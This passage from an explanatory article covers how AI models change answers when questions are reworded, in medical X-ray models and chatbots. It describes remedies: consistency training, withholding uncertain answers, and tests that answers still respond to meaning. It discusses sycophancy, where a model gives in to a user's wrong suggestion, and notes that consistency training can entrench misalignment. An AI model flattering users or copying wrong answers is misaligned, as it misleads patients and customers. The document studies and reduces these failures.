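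A model may also become stable only on the phrasings it trained on. AlphaNeural's *A small, MedGemma-faithful chest-X-ray model* describes a model with a flip rate of 4.8% after training on every phrasing in a collection. When it trained on half of them, the rate was 26.6% on the 24 it had not seen. Training on a single phrasing gave 65.9% on the unseen ones, so training on more phrasings helped a great deal, but much of the apparent stability came from having seen the test phrasings before. These figures come from a model card, a short description published with a model, and are weaker evidence than a full study. A fair test of any fine-tuned model should at least use kinds of rewording that its training left out.

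### Consistency training for chatbots

The X-ray method requires a correct answer for every training question, while consistency training for chatbots uses the model's own answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of consistency training on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off.

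Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a plain question. The wrapped prompt adds something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The current model answers the clean prompt, and training then raises the probability of that same reply after the wrapped prompt:

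loss = −ln *P*(reply to the clean prompt | wrapped prompt)

The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model to bring its internal representations, or activations, for the wrapped prompt closer to those the original model had for the clean prompt. It does this by reducing the average squared distance between them over all layers. It compares activations only at the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because matching at every position made training unstable.

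Before building ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied only one layer's activations, the rate was 65%.

Both forms of training reduced sycophancy about equally well, though ACT tended to reduce it slightly more. Neither harmed general knowledge as measured by MMLU. With BCT, the MMLU scores of the two 27-billion-parameter models rose by about two standard errors, while ACT tended to raise MMLU scores less. BCT was better than ACT at making models refuse harmful requests more reliably.

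When the researchers trained on replies from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results were worse than with BCT on every model, except for a tie on sycophancy for the smallest. Imitating a weaker model can lower the new model's quality, and old replies may follow rules that the developer has since changed. BCT avoids both problems by generating new replies each time, but this requires an extra pass over the training prompts.

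These experiments removed the effect of an added opinion, which is a larger and more specific change than a paraphrase. A developer could use paraphrases as the wrapped prompts, but the measured gains might not carry over. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) lists sycophancy, resistance to jailbreaks and drift in a chatbot's persona as the uses so far.

Consistency training also copies the clean answer whether or not it is right. If the shop's chatbot wrongly refuses a return under the plain wording but correctly allows it under another, training on the plain wording teaches it to refuse under both, so more customers get the wrong answer. This can also happen with safety. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines the problem for both BCT and ACT, and *Rate Matching* cites a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that such training can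 worsen a model's existing misalignment. Developers should therefore check the clean answers before training on them, which makes the method less convenient.

### Withholding uncertain answers

A service can also leave the model unchanged, withhold the answers most likely to flip, and pass those questions to a person. Uncertainty can be measured by the entropy of the probabilities of yes and no, this time without dividing by ln 2. The entropy is 0.69 when yes and no are equally likely, 0.68 when yes has a probability of 0.57, and 0.10 when yes has a probability of 0.98. High entropy means a small margin, so this method catches flips that happen close to the boundary. It needs no extra runs because the model already computes the probabilities when it answers.

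The April 2026 study of predictive entropy tested this on MedGemma 4B, mostly after fine-tuning. It used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen answer that flips has higher entropy than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.823 on 861 questions from PadChest, the Spanish collection, and 0.821 on 196 American ones. A second model, LLaVA-Rad, reached 0.83.

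Withholding the least certain fifth of the PadChest answers and passing them to a person cut the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7% among the remaining answers, which had an error rate of 3.3%. About 104 of the 861 answers flipped, and only about 65 of those were among the 172 withheld, so the rule missed more than a third of the flips. The other 107 or so withheld answers were stable and didn't need a person's review on grounds of stability.

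Another version of the paper reports much weaker results on the same number of PadChest questions, with an AUROC of 0.711. Withholding a fifth of the answers lowered the flip rate only from 43.5% to 35.1%. For the model without fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.593 on the Spanish questions and 0.518 on the American ones, hardly better than guessing. On the American questions, that model was usually confident even about answers that flipped, with an average entropy of 0.15, as in the earlier pleural fluid example. A service should therefore test the threshold on its own model and questions before relying on it.

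If a chatbot returns only text, the service can ask the same question several times, group the replies by meaning and calculate the entropy over the groups. With GPT-4o on 706 questions about medical images, discarding the high-entropy questions raised accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, but left only 334 questions answered. These figures measure errors, not how often rewording a question changes the answer. The method also multiplies the number of model calls needed for each question.

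*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that uncertainty scores for questions about medical images fail in systematic ways, even when they look reliable in standard tests. The scores still helped predict which answers would not hold up when the question changed.

### Why one model has two flip rates

Without fine-tuning, the same model flips on 74% of the PadChest questions in the entropy study. In PSF-Med, its rate on Spanish questions is 13.1%. Part of the gap arises because PSF-Med's figure is labelled as a share of paraphrases, while the entropy study's is a share of questions, each with about 4.9 rewrites. If 13.1% of those rewrites caused a flip, at most 4.9 × 13.1%, or about 64%, of the questions could contain one, and only if no question had two. The difference in counting therefore can't explain the whole gap. PSF-Med also reports a per-question rate of 42.4%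 for a set of 3,812 Spanish questions.

The rewrites may have differed too. PSF-Med's 13.1% covers only paraphrases that passed its judge, which rejected nearly all paraphrases containing negation. The entropy study compared several definitions of a flip, one of which included all rewrites. If the 74% uses that definition, some of those flips were correct responses to a changed question, and some of the improvement after fine-tuning may be over-stability. The papers don't explain the rest of the gap. SAIL Lab now publishes a leaderboard that counts paraphrase pairs throughout, which at least removes the confusion over denominators.

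### Answers that should still change

A model that gives the same answer to every question never flips, and several of these remedies can push a model toward doing that. In one version of the entropy study, LLaVA-Rad without fine-tuning answered yes to 99.3% of the PadChest questions and flipped on only 1.5%. Ranking the models by flip rate alone would have put it far ahead of MedGemma.

Each remedy therefore needs a second test with edits that *should* change the answer. For X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the image with another patient's. Clamping the phrasing feature raised the share of answers that changed after the swap from 30.8% to 32.4%, so the model's answers had not become more stable because it ignored the image. Rewriting questions in the standard form left the share almost unchanged, at 30.2%.

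Each remedy for text needs its own test that the chatbot still responds to differences in meaning. A remedy that rewrites questions in a standard form should preserve details such as whether a box has been opened. A chatbot trained to resist users' wrong suggestions should also be tested with correct ones, because a model that rejects every suggestion would do well on wrong ones alone. Niu and Bansal's training penalty for negated messages also served to keep the model responsive to changes in meaning.

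A single score can measure both requirements. For each question, the tester writes a paraphrase and a third version whose correct answer is different, and counts a success only if the model gets all three right. In the shop example, the three questions could be the two headphones messages and one about a return after the deadline. A chatbot that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that answers yes or no at random succeeds about one time in eight.
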